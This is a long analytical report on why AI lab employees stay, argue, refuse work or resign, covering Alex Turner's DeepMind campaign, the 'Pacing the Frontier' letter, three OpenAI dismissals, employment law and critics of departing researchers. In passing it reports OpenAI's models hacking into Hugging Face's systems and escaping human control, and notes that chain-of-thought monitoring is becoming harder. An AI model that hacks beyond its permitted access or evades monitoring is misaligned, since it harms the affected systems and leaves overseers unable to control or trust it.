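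Employees also learn about problems early. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that people who work on safety "see risks before anyone else". All three had just lost their jobs at OpenAI, but they still urged their former colleagues to keep holding the company to its mission.

Some safety research is also hard to do outside the labs. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read this "chain of thought" for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. Tomek Korbak studied why this monitoring had become harder with OpenAI's Astra models. Anyone studying that would want the newest model, the details of its training and its unedited reasoning, but the labs seldom give outsiders all three. A university researcher with a smaller model might not see the problem.

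The last argument for staying is that a less careful person may take the job. Suppose that five people vote on whether to launch a model, and three of them usually want more testing. If one of the three resigns and the company appoints somebody less cautious, the cautious side will lose the close votes it used to win. But if only one of the five was cautious, that person was already losing every vote, so their resignation changes no outcomes. The argument is therefore strong for people whose vote or veto sometimes decides the matter, but weak for most engineers, who have neither. O'Callahan stayed at DeepMind for a different reason. He thought his work on chips was far from the danger.

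The main weakness of the case for staying is that it can justify keeping quiet. James Thomson, who worked on East Asia in the Kennedy and Johnson administrations, called this the "effectiveness trap" in a 1968 essay on how officials who doubted the Vietnam War had gone along with it. An official gives way on one issue to keep his influence for a more important one, then does the same when that one arrives. Hirschman drew on Thomson's essay and noted that a government can even find a tame dissenter useful, because he makes it look open to argument. One way for an engineer to guard against the trap is to decide in advance what would make them leave, and tell somebody.

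Jobs with influence over safety may also not last. When OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving, The Next Web listed the teams the company had already closed. OpenAI dissolved Jan Leike's team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it. Another, which prepared for human-level AI, ended that October, and a third lasted 16 months before OpenAI disbanded it in February 2026. But the first two teams ended when their leaders left and might have survived longer if the leaders had stayed, so this record doesn't clearly favour leaving.

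### Alex Turner's campaign

Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, spent the first months of 2026 trying to change Google's policy from inside, and wrote a detailed account of the effort after he left. In January, Department of Homeland Security officers killed at least two people. Turner learned that Google sold cloud services to the agencies involved, and wanted the company to stop.

His aim soon widened. In February the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its contract's restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. It threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" if it refused, which could lose the company much of its business. Anthropic refused. Turner expected Google to face the same demand and wanted it to refuse too.

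Turner's plan depended on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, because he thought a few star researchers mattered more than a hundred ordinary engineers. Dean had also signed a public pledge in 2018 to have no part in lethal autonomous weapons, as had Hassabis and DeepMind. Turner sent Dean an unsolicited message, and Dean suggested he write to Hassabis, to Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai and to the head of its cloud business. None of the three replied, but Dean agreed to have lunch with Turner.

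The Pentagon's ultimatum came while Turner was in Paris at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. The association's founder, Stuart Russell, had campaigned against autonomous weapons for over a decade, and Turner had once worked in his laboratory. Turner asked for a public statement from Russell and from the association. By Turner's account, Russell agreed to try. On stage, Russell called the Pentagon's conduct an "extortion racket", and the association's interim director, Mark Nitzberg, promised that the members would vote on a statement. Almost everyone in the hall raised a hand in favour of one, but the promised vote never took place.

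Nitzberg gave Turner several reasons. One was that there wasn't enough time before the Pentagon's deadline. Turner accepted this, since Russell had only promised to act if time allowed. Another was that Anthropic had already made its own position public. Turner thought this made no sense as a reason not to support Anthropic, and Google didn't sign its contract for another two months. He kept writing to Nitzberg, asking at least for private introductions to people at Google, but got no answer.

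Turner had more success inside Google. He posted a message about the ultimatum in a DeepMind discussion channel, and more than 125 colleagues reacted with a heart. He wrote to them privately about a petition asking Dean to fight for restrictions. Over 250 people signed it, according to Turner's newsletter, turntrout.

When Anthropic sued the Pentagon, a non-profit organised an amicus brief, in which outsiders give a court their views on a case. Turner got Dean to sign it and was responsible for eight of the eighteen signatures from DeepMind. The New York Times reported in March that the Google signatures had added to some officials' doubts about relying on the company, since its staff had already made it give up Project Maven.

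Turner then used his holiday to write a 25-page proposal for rules on military contracts. It allowed uses such as missile defence, but ruled out weapons that choose targets without human control and the profiling of people who are not under suspicion. A seven-member body would review contracts and could delay a deal by at most ten days. Google's cloud division, which sells to the government, would hold two seats.

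The review body would only give advice, so Pichai could ignore it. But once a year the company would have to tell all of its AI staff about each time this happened, and it would have to give notice before abolishing the body. Google had removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from its published principles in 2025, and Turner wanted a safeguard that it couldn't remove so easily. He also included some clauses he was willing to lose in negotiation. He got comments from specialists in military and surveillance law, and one leading expert called the proposal "actually pretty good".

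Turner took the proposal to his lunch with Dean on 17 March and suggested that Dean head the review body. Dean didn't take up the idea, and Turner has kept the rest of the conversation private. Two weeks later he sent the proposal straight to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff assess it. They passed him to junior colleagues, who liked the proposal but said an answer would take months. Turner explained that months might be too long to wait, and offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer questions. The senior staff stopped replying.

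Throughout this, senior managers had told Turner not to worry, saying that the leadership shared his concerns and would never agree to "all lawful use". Late one night in April, he learned from a group chat outside the company that Google had signed the contract. Its language on autonomous weapons and surveillance was not binding. He says he couldn't do any more work after that, and he left on 9 June without another job.

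Few employees could have tried harder than Turner, who kept his campaign away from the press, brought management a draft it could use, and reached DeepMind's chief executive. But he found out about the contract from a chat group, which suggests that ordinary employees can lack information when it matters most.

Google DeepMind is only one company, and this was an unusually hard case because the government had just shown what it would do to a company that refused. Turner himself says that Google's ethics review appears to have led it to stop bidding for a drone contract, so internal objections may work better when less is at stake. He asks when the influence of people who stayed would ever produce a binding restriction, if it couldn't here. They could reasonably answer that it works on smaller matters, but that is far from being able to stop the company from doing something terrible.

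Turner's criticism of Dean is less convincing. He infers that Dean never threatened to resign, reasoning that such a threat would have won at least some binding terms. But he also accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected his own terms, leaving Google to sign without them or walk away. The lack of binding terms is therefore weak evidence of what Dean said to Pichai in private. Dean left Google in August for his start-up and did not give the contract as a reason. Turner welcomed the news and wrote that Dean was now keeping his pledge, whatever his motive.

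Turner's argument about the pledge itself is stronger. He thinks those who signed it and stayed at Google should explain how the two are consistent, say they no longer hold to the pledge, or resign. Someone might object that Google has only failed to forbid autonomous weapons and hasn't helped to build any. Turner answers that choosing not to know how a customer uses the product doesn't remove responsibility. Lepora and Goodin would agree, since their test covers what a contributor should have known.

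Hassabis had defended Google's change of policy before Turner published his account. He said that "nothing's changed about our principles" even though the bans had gone, because the company still asked whether a project's benefits substantially outweighed its harms. He also thought that Google had to work with democratic governments. Turner objected that a company can always persuade itself that the benefits are larger, which is why rules are made beforehand. A company can also work with a government while refusing some of its requests, as Anthropic did.

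The outcome at Anthropic counts against Turner's conclusion that "a seat at the table" doesn't work, because Anthropic's leaders had one too and held to their restrictions at considerable risk to the company. But they had the power to refuse, while Turner had to persuade someone else to.

### Pacing the Frontier

Employees can also argue together. In February, hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed "We Will Not Be Divided", a letter asking both companies to keep refusing the Pentagon's demands, as Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* reported. Within days, OpenAI announced a Pentagon contract that it said protected the same limits as Anthropic's, though some analysts found large loopholes in it. Google signed its own contract with the Pentagon in April.

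The letter O'Callahan signed, *Pacing the Frontier*, came out on 28 July 2026 and had a friendlier reception. It asks the US government to help prepare for slowing AI development, not to slow it now. OpenAI endorsed it, saying that AI might one day speed up its own development so much that "the world will need to pace the rate of AI advancement" (quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

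The number of signatories kept rising, so reports give different totals. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) gives 1,134 on the day of publication. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports more than 1,200 by the next day. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026) gives 1,273 on 30 July, and Willison (2026) gives 1,324 on 2 August.

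A copy of the first day's list, saved by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, shows that 533 of the 1,134 signers came from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Even so, 267 people, almost a quarter, withheld their names. Some may value their privacy, but it is odd that people would need anonymity to take the same position as company leaders.

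The letter asks governments to act because of the pressure to race that Adler described. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by pressing ahead whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. If that describes the labs, an employee who persuades only their own management to slow down may achieve very little. Employees of several labs who together ask for rules that bind every lab are at least addressing the pressure to race. They can also speak with an authority that outsiders lack, and 1,300 people who still work in the industry are harder to dismiss as disgruntled than one who has quit.

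But most of them gave up little by signing. The letter did not commit them to anything if the government ignored it, and their employers could support it while continuing to race. The letter tests whether employees can be heard when management agrees with them, which is a much easier test than Turner's.

Signing was not always enough for the signers, either. The first day's list includes Bilal Chughtai, Josh Engels, Jacob Coxon, Robert O'Callahan, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, all of whom had left their labs for reasons of conscience by the end of October. These six are a tiny fraction of the signers, but they account for every named departure after July in this report's table. For them at least, arguing and leaving were stages of one process, much as Hirschman would have expected.

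### Three dismissals at OpenAI

People who plan to stay and argue can do so only if the company keeps employing them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Wang had coined the term "pacing" for a deliberate slowdown. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems that summer. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the non-profit that OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident.

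OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no details (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports the company's claim that each had broken the rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluator. According to an internal memo, OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

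The researchers each report a different explanation:

- Korbak says a manager told him, without putting it in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job.
- Balesni says he heard that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, with a hint that he had leaked company secrets. He denies this. Korbak and colleagues write that he was working on an agreement between companies to keep their models' reasoning readable, that senior people knew about it, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
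- Wang says the reason was her access to an executive's email. The company had given her this access for recruiting, and she says she had asked the IT department to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

They also deny leaking to The Information, a news site that reported in September on a technique behind the Astra model that might make models harder to monitor, and they point out that the article damaged their own work. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

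The public evidence doesn't settle whether a real investigation found three separate breaches or the company wanted to remove three people and looked for reasons. Either could be expected to produce three separate explanations. METR would know what Korbak told it, but it declined to comment to NPR. Wang concedes that she opened an email she shouldn't have seen, though if her account is accurate, few employers would dismiss anyone for it. It would help to know whether other employees had done similar things and kept their jobs.

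OpenAI's next steps may be more informative. The three asked it to keep its promise to give outside evaluators regular access, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to write down how staff may work with outside safety groups. OpenAI said it agreed with all of this. If it then gives METR and others the access it promised, the suspicion that it wanted to shut them out will look much weaker.

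The dismissals weaken the case for staying even if OpenAI was entirely in the right. Safety researchers are useful inside a lab partly because they know its secrets and can bring in outside experts, but both can get them accused of mishandling information. If they can't tell what they are allowed to share, the sensible ones will be cautious and say less. The people dismissed were also capable and had years of experience in the field. Unlike people who resign, they couldn't choose when or why they left, and they immediately lost access to OpenAI's models and internal discussions.

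### Erin Maus and the law on refusing

Some employees want only to be excused from one part of the job, not to argue about company policy. Erin Maus, a 34-year-old software engineer at an entertainment technology company in North Carolina, asked in April 2026 to be exempted from using AI. She is a Unitarian Universalist, part of a liberal religion without a fixed creed, and she objected to AI on ethical and environmental grounds. Her employer agreed in mid-May. She now writes and checks her code by hand, and told Business Insider that she finished her tasks as quickly as a colleague who used AI, according to Futurism.

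Her request relied on Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bars American employers with at least fifteen workers from discriminating on the basis of religion. Since 1972 it has also required them to accommodate a worker's religious practice, unless this would cause "undue hardship" to the business.

Once a worker reports a conflict, the employer has to look for a reasonable change to the job. It needn't be the change the worker wanted, so Maus's employer might have offered her a different post where nobody used AI. The employer can refuse to make any change only if every workable one would be too great a burden.

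For decades, employers could easily show that accommodating a worker's religious practice was an undue hardship. In 1977, in a case about an airline worker who kept a Saturday Sabbath, the Supreme Court said that anything more than a trivial cost met that standard. It raised the standard in *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023). Gerald Groff, an evangelical Christian who delivered mail in rural Pennsylvania, refused to work on Sundays after the Postal Service began delivering Amazon parcels then. All nine justices held that an employer must show a burden that is "substantial in the overall context" of its business, given its size and operating costs. Other workers' resentment of an exemption doesn't count by itself, but the extra work it leaves them does count if there is so much that the business suffers. The Court sent the case back for a lower court to decide, under this test, whether Groff should have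 had his Sundays off.

If coding by hand makes an engineer on $150,000 a year 10 per cent slower, the exemption costs about $15,000 a year. A company with thousands of employees could hardly call that substantial, but a company of fifteen people with thin profits might. The cost will also grow if AI tools improve. If Maus's colleagues eventually finish in a day what takes her two weeks, her employer could reasonably reconsider whether it can afford the exemption.

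The entertainment site The A.V. Club notes that one employer's decision sets no legal precedent, but lawyers expect more such requests. Law360 predicts that some employees will cite Pope Leo's encyclical on AI, even though one can read it as guidance on using the technology well rather than an objection to it. An employer can't dismiss a request on that ground alone, because the law protects the worker's beliefs even if their church doesn't share them. Maus's denomination, for example, had no firm position on AI.

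The Supreme Court made this point in 1981, in a case similar to that of an engineer leaving an AI lab. Eddie Thomas, a Jehovah's Witness, worked in an Indiana foundry that made sheet steel. When it closed, his employer moved him to a department that made tank turrets. He looked for another post in the company, found that all the remaining departments made weapons, and quit. Indiana denied him unemployment pay.

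A fellow Jehovah's Witness at the plant saw nothing wrong with working on the turrets, and Thomas admitted that he would have been willing to make steel that might end up in a tank. The Court still ruled for him, and said that judges should not decide whether the line he had drawn was reasonable. The case concerned his constitutional claim to unemployment pay, so it didn't give him a right to keep his job on other terms. But it shows how far American courts will respect a believer's own view of when a contribution becomes too direct.

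### Moral beliefs that are not religious

Most people who object to AI work have secular reasons, but Title VII sometimes covers them. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces the act, counts moral or ethical beliefs about right and wrong as religious if a person holds them as strongly as others hold traditional religious views. It took this test from two Supreme Court cases about men who refused to fight. In the later one, in 1970, the Court treated Elliott Welsh as a conscientious objector even though he said his objection to war came from reading history and sociology. David Durman, the humanist at the University of Kentucky, does not believe in a god but won his exemption from using AI.

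However strongly it is held, the belief has to concern something like how one ought to live, and courts exclude opinions that are essentially political, economic or scientific. In 2017 a federal appeals court ruled against Paul Fallon, a hospital worker who refused a flu vaccine because he thought that it might do more harm than good and that taking it would therefore violate his conscience. The judges saw this as a medical opinion combined with a general moral rule against harming oneself.

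Coxon might have had the same difficulty if he had asked Anthropic to excuse him from pretraining. His objection depended on a forecast that the race to superintelligence could kill everyone, and on the ordinary moral rule that one shouldn't gamble with other people's lives. An employer could call that a scientific opinion. O'Callahan shared much of the forecast, but he also believed that God would judge his part in speeding up AI, which is plainly religious. The law could therefore treat two engineers differently even though they feared the same thing and asked for the same exemption. A pacifist who refused to adapt a model for choosing targets would probably be protected whether or not he believed in God, because Welsh's belief was also an objection to killing.

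In Britain, where DeepMind has its headquarters, equality law protects philosophical beliefs as well as religious ones. A tribunal ruled in 2009 that a belief in man-made climate change, and in a duty to act on it, could qualify. But British employers have no general duty to accommodate a belief. The employee would usually have to show that a company rule put people with that belief at a disadvantage and that the company couldn't justify the rule.

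### Using AI and building it

Maus's employer still gets the working software it wanted, because AI was only a method, and programmers had managed without it until a couple of years before. An engineer who trains models can't refuse that work and still deliver what the company pays for, which is the models. If Coxon had stopped doing pretraining, Anthropic would have lost the work it employed Coxon to do, and no court would call that a minor cost.

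An employer can sometimes solve this with a transfer. Google has many engineers who work on maps or email, so it could probably move someone who no longer wanted to build AI. At a company like Anthropic or OpenAI, almost every job helps to make, sell or run the models, so a conscientious objector there would be in much the same position as Thomas when he looked for a department that didn't make weapons.

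A transfer also doesn't help someone who objects to the employer. Liguori already worked on saving electricity, and changing her duties would not have altered Google's contracts with the American and Israeli governments. Title VII can entitle workers to different duties, but not to a say in whom the company sells to.

Refusing a single project is more promising. Ruth could refuse only the army's version of the model, as the Catholic adviser would tell her to, and her lab could easily give that task to someone else. Mayrhofer did something similar during his notice period at Google.

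Medicine has long had rules for this kind of refusal. Under the Abortion Act 1967, nobody in Britain with a conscientious objection has to take part in an abortion, except to save the patient's life or prevent grave permanent injury. Two Catholic midwives in Glasgow argued that this also excused them from supervising staff who took part, but in 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that it covered only hands-on work. A lab that wrote a similar clause into its contracts would have to decide whether it covered indirect work. A narrow clause would let Ruth refuse to build the army's version, but it wouldn't help a manager who assigns that work or an engineer whose general improvements end up in the army's version.

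Such a clause would also free objectors from having to prove that their beliefs resemble a religion. A company might welcome it as a way to keep good engineers who would otherwise resign. The main complaint against the clause is that when these engineers stay, the army still gets its model and the people most likely to object go quiet.

The lab would only be in difficulty if so many engineers refused that it couldn't staff the project. It could easily accommodate one engineer who refuses military work, but fifty might stop the contract. Title VII would then protect them less, because an employer can count the combined burden of similar exemptions when it argues undue hardship. The company would have a much better legal case for making them choose between the work and the job.

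## The sceptics' case against those who leave

Engineers who quit an AI lab and say why are often criticised, sometimes by people who dislike the labs as much as the engineers do. Critics say that the engineers' warnings advertise the product, that nobody can check them, and that the engineers seek publicity. They also accuse some of getting rich before objecting, of having built what they condemn, or of not understanding how companies work. Most of this criticism concerns Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 reached far more people than any before it, and Mrinank Sharma, whose letter that February was easier to mock.

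### What a bad motive can show

Several of these charges are about why a person spoke rather than whether they were right. A locksmith who warns about burglars may only want to sell locks, but if he shows his customers the police figures, they can check them regardless of his motive. Similarly, an engineer who thought David Parnas had resigned out of spite could still judge his essays on missile-defence software by their content.

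Motive matters when listeners can't check a claim and have to rely on the speaker. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a lab is dangerously careless. An honest employee would resign with a warning 60 per cent of the time if the lab were careless and 10 per cent of the time if it weren't. The warning is six times as likely if the lab is careless, so hearing it should raise the listener's estimate from 10 to 40 per cent. If the listener then learns that the employee profits from such warnings and would have issued one whether or not the lab was careless, the estimate should return to 10 per cent. It shouldn't fall any lower, because the employee's unreliability isn't evidence that the lab is safe.

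A person of good character can also be wrong. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long criticised exaggerated claims about AI. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) rejected Coxon's worst fear but defended him against people who were spreading falsehoods about his career and calling him a Democratic operative without real evidence. Marcus thought Coxon was well placed to report what people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe, but that some of his other statements were speculative or outside his expertise.

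### Doom as advertising

Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who warn of extinction are really saying their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. Serazio (2026) makes a similar case in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, calls the practice "criti-hype", exaggerated self-criticism that promotes a technology's power.

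A company could profit from the idea that its product might kill people, because a machine that could overpower humanity could presumably also do most people's jobs, and investors would pay a great deal for a share in that. A lab might be worth $10 trillion if its AI becomes that capable and $200 billion if it doesn't. Investors who put the chance of success at 5 per cent would value the lab at about $690 billion today. If alarming talk persuaded them that the chance was 10 per cent, they would value it at nearly $1.2 trillion. The risk of extinction takes little off the price, because extinction would make all their other investments worthless too.

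The timing of Coxon's warning added to the suspicion. Anthropic had filed confidentially in June to go public and reportedly hoped to list its shares as early as mid-October (Fortune, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded that he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed, but he also set out how the company would keep developing AI (paddo, *I Agree With Jacob*, 2026). By November Anthropic had set a price range that valued it at up to $1.4 trillion (Marcus, *Just say no to Anthropic's IPO*, 2026).

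This explains Coxon's own conduct poorly. He denied that his warning was a marketing stunt, and he had given up his Anthropic shares. The warning also caused trouble for the company it was supposedly promoting. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* describes the company having to defend its record while it prepared to list.

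The charge is more plausible against executives, who keep their shares and can follow a warning with the claim that their own company is the safest. The technology journalist Brian Merchant suggested in On the Media's *How Anthropic Became Holier Than Thou* that Anthropic's image as the ethical AI company was helping to raise its valuation.

People without shares may also have a reason to exaggerate the danger. It is flattering to think that one's work could decide the fate of humanity, even for someone who has given up equity. But an outsider with a reputation for seeing through hype has a similar reason to think the danger is small, so accusing the other side of vanity doesn't help either side's case much.

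Seymour also complains that talk of extinction distracts people from the damage AI is already doing. He may be right, but extinction could still be a real danger. The complaint hardly applies to Sofia Liguori or Zoë Hitzig, who resigned over military contracts and advertisements that already existed.

### Too vague to check

In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, a Fortune commentary published two days after Coxon resigned, Forlini (2026) admired him for giving up his shares, which she thought protected him from the charge of preaching restraint while making millions. But she found his post too vague to act on. He didn't name a project to stop, an executive who should go or a law that would help, and he supplied no emails or examples of leaders ignoring a danger. The post didn't help her answer a friend, an arts reporter, who had asked what to do about the impending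 apocalypse.

The journalist Taylor Lorenz, whom Forlini quotes, accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and expected terrible policy to follow. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon wasn't blowing the whistle on either company, because he had revealed nothing about their practices that wasn't already public.

These critics question Coxon's evidence, and their objection would stand even if everyone agreed that he was sincere. But they are partly asking for proof of something he didn't allege. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, so there may have been no incriminating email to publish. Forlini herself saw one advantage in his lack of detail, since other researchers may find it easier to speak up if the first one hasn't set a high standard of proof.

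Bryan Cantrill, a software engineer whose essay Willison (2026) quotes, made an objection that is harder to answer. Coxon had mentioned attacks on critical infrastructure and "extinction-level bioweapons" without explaining how either would come about, and he is not an expert on them. He could have explained them without secret documents, just as an engineer who can't publish the plans of a bridge can still say which part will fail and why. Cantrill had once caused a needless panic among less technical friends, and concluded that experts should be most careful when they raise an alarm, because the public has to trust them.

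Sharma's letter gave readers even less to check. Rich Stanton, in PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost*, called it one of the wackiest letters anyone would ever read. The letter had four footnotes, cited a book on CosmoErotic Humanism and ended with a poem. Stanton wrote that this might be the first time he had thought somebody should have used ChatGPT instead of writing a letter. He also quoted a social media user who called the AI safety resignation letter a literary genre and looked forward to a "Best Of" anthology.

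The security specialist Davi Ottenheimer made the serious version of this complaint in flyingpenguin's *Anthropic AI Safety Lead Can’t Hack It*. Sharma had written of constant pressure to "set aside what matters most", but didn't say who applied it or what anyone had set aside. Ottenheimer contrasted him with Christopher Wylie, who exposed the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica by saying exactly what it had done. He also noted that the day after Sharma resigned, Anthropic itself reported that its Opus 4.6 model had an "elevated susceptibility to harmful misuse", including for chemical weapons.

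Sharma's confidentiality agreement excuses some of his vagueness, but readers still couldn't tell whether he had seen a scandal or ordinary workplace compromises.

### Managing the press

In an essay on his site, Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert looked at how Coxon's warning had spread. Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal before he posted anything, and Lambert suspected that he had also asked AI safety groups in advance to pass the message on. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI in 2024, appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. Lambert thought this looked like a well-run campaign, but he called it "opportunistic media coordination" and saw no conspiracy. Interviews with Time and Wired soon followed, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*.

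Lambert believed that Coxon was sincere and had no idea how far the post would spread. He thought it succeeded because "fear sells", since fear makes a simple, gripping story. Earlier warnings had quickly faded from attention, he wrote, but people had become more receptive since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems that summer. Coxon, too, credited the timing.

Arranging an exclusive is to be expected of someone who resigns to warn the public, and Lambert accepts that it is normal practice. Coxon's exclusive shows that he wanted people to hear him, which he never hid.

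The size of a warning's audience is weak evidence that the warning is true. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares Coxon's post, which drew more than 100 million views within days, with a very similar 2024 post by Jan Leike that drew 6.1 million. One explanation he offers is what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. People find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it, so they repeat it, and others then hear it more often. This can happen just as easily whether or not the claim is true.

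But publicity of this kind can mislead people about what experts think. Lambert considers human extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, although he takes seriously the risk that AI will cause disasters such as attacks on critical infrastructure. He complained that some of the most extreme views were the ones that had reached the public. Experts who expect serious but manageable trouble are less newsworthy, so readers who judge expert opinion by the news will probably think it gloomier than it is, even if every expert in the news is honest.

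### Getting rich first

Stanton ended his account of Sharma's plans by guessing that "maybe his stocks just vested or something". In *AI researcher at Anthropic quits job to write Poetry*, a thread begun by Louanne Learning on a writers' forum, an anonymous poster saw no virtue in the resignation. The poster thought Sharma had made enough money to be comfortable at a young age and was giving up his job now that he could afford to.

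Landymore reports in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* that Sharma had worked at Anthropic since 2023. Coxon told Axios that staff there must stay six months before their shares vest. If similar terms applied to Sharma, he almost certainly owned some shares when he left. But neither critic showed how many he had or whether any had vested that week.

Even if Stanton guessed correctly, waiting for a vesting date isn't proof of bad faith. Anyone who keeps their vested shares also stands to lose money if their criticism hurts the company, which is a reason to believe them a little more.

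Coxon's critics attacked him for leaving too soon. Tenbarge (2026) wrote in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all* that he had reportedly worked at Anthropic for about six weeks, or a few months at most. He had actually worked there for four months, after more than two years at OpenAI. If critics dismiss people who leave early for knowing too little and people who leave late for having taken the money, the public has hardly any insiders left to believe.

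### Building what they condemn

Coxon worked on major projects at OpenAI, including GPT-4o, Gizmodo notes. If he is right about the danger, he spent three years adding to it.

The writer and computer scientist Cal Newport made a related charge against Coxon's former employer, Anthropic. When the company's Evan Hubinger agreed that AI could kill everyone, Newport treated the statement as a threat in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, because the company was building the technology it feared. The same reasoning counts against any researcher who trained models while believing that AI could kill everyone.

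Coxon can answer the charge of hypocrisy by pointing out that he stopped, but his work on earlier models makes the charge of complicity harder to answer. In a 2006 essay, the philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that people involved in a wrong can lose the right to condemn others for it, even when their criticism is correct. So even if Coxon is in no position to condemn his former colleagues, he could still be right about the danger.

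His past even makes him a better witness. He knows how the labs train their models because he did it himself, and by giving his warning he admits that much of his career was a mistake, which people don't usually do lightly.

### Naive about companies

Ottenheimer replied "Water is wet" to Sharma's remark about how hard it is to let values govern actions. A social media user quoted by Stanton wrote that a job is a job and that Sharma could have resigned in one sentence. Although most adults know that employers compromise, Anthropic has long presented itself as more responsible than its rivals, so its customers and staff should want to know if it bends its principles as readily as other companies do.

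Lambert accused lab employees of a different kind of naivety. He thinks many of them, especially at Anthropic, are "out of touch" and work with "a religious energy" that distorts their forecasts. He thinks they exaggerate how much AI can speed up its own development, because they underestimate the human bottlenecks in building models and dividing up a company's resources. He expects AI to become superhuman at some research tasks but stay weak at others that need intuition or creativity, and calls the result "lossy self-improvement".

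Bottlenecks limit how much AI can speed up research. Suppose that AI does 80 per cent of a lab's research work ten times faster than people did, while the rest, such as deciding which team gets the computers, takes as long as before. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 28, with 8 for the automated part and 20 for the rest. Even if the AI worked instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so the lab can't go more than five times faster until it speeds up the human part too.

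If Lambert is right, Coxon's timetable is too short, however honest he is. But a fivefold speedup would still fit five years of progress into one, and safety research might not keep up. Lambert also admits that these researchers have forecast AI's abilities better than he could have. A commenter on his essay pointed out that OpenAI's models had escaped human control at Hugging Face without any runaway self-improvement.

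Human bottlenecks can also make AI more dangerous. Lambert himself says that OpenAI sometimes took weeks to discover its models' hacking, and he doubts that the labs will stay cautious for long under pressure to grow. A company whose disorganisation keeps it from building superintelligence quickly may also fail to notice when a model escapes its control.

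## Whether a departure changes anything

Someone can think that Jacob Coxon was sincere, and even right about the danger, but that his resignation achieved nothing because Anthropic could replace him with another pretraining researcher. Hinton consoled himself with the same thought about his own career, and the older chemist put it to George in Williams's example. Career advisers call this the replaceability argument, which holds that if somebody else would do the job just as well, a person does no harm by taking it and no good by leaving.

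People who leave because they refuse to take part in a wrong, as Rotblat did, don't have to answer this argument. It matters to those who hope their departure will slow the work down or change the company's mind.

### Glover on "someone else will"

The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the excuse in a 1975 essay, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", which the journal Etyka later published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). His main example is a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons and says, truthfully, that someone else would otherwise take it. Glover pointed out that this would excuse almost anything, since there is always someone willing to work as a hired killer or a torturer. But he found the excuse hard to refute, because he thought that consequences decide whether an act is right.

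Glover separated two claims that people tend to confuse. One is that my contribution is too small to matter. To argue against it, he imagined a village where a hundred people are sitting down to lunch, each with a bowl of a hundred beans. A hundred armed bandits arrive, and each takes one bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit can say that he harmed nobody, yet the villagers have no lunch. Glover concluded that where harm comes in degrees, each person is responsible for a share of it even if nobody could detect that share, so each bandit has in effect stolen one lunch.

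He made an exception for outcomes with a sharp threshold, such as elections, where an extra vote for a candidate who has already won changes nothing. AI could do harm that grows gradually or harm that depends on a threshold. If better models make cyberattacks gradually worse, everyone who improves the models contributes to the harm. But if the harm depends on which lab builds superintelligence first, one engineer's work makes a difference only in a very close race.

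The other claim is that one person's contribution makes no difference, because someone else would do the same work. People often reply, "What if everyone did that?" Glover thought this reply didn't answer the claim. In his example, a scientist takes a job only because an equally able person would otherwise take it. If everyone acted on that condition, the results would be no worse than if one person did.

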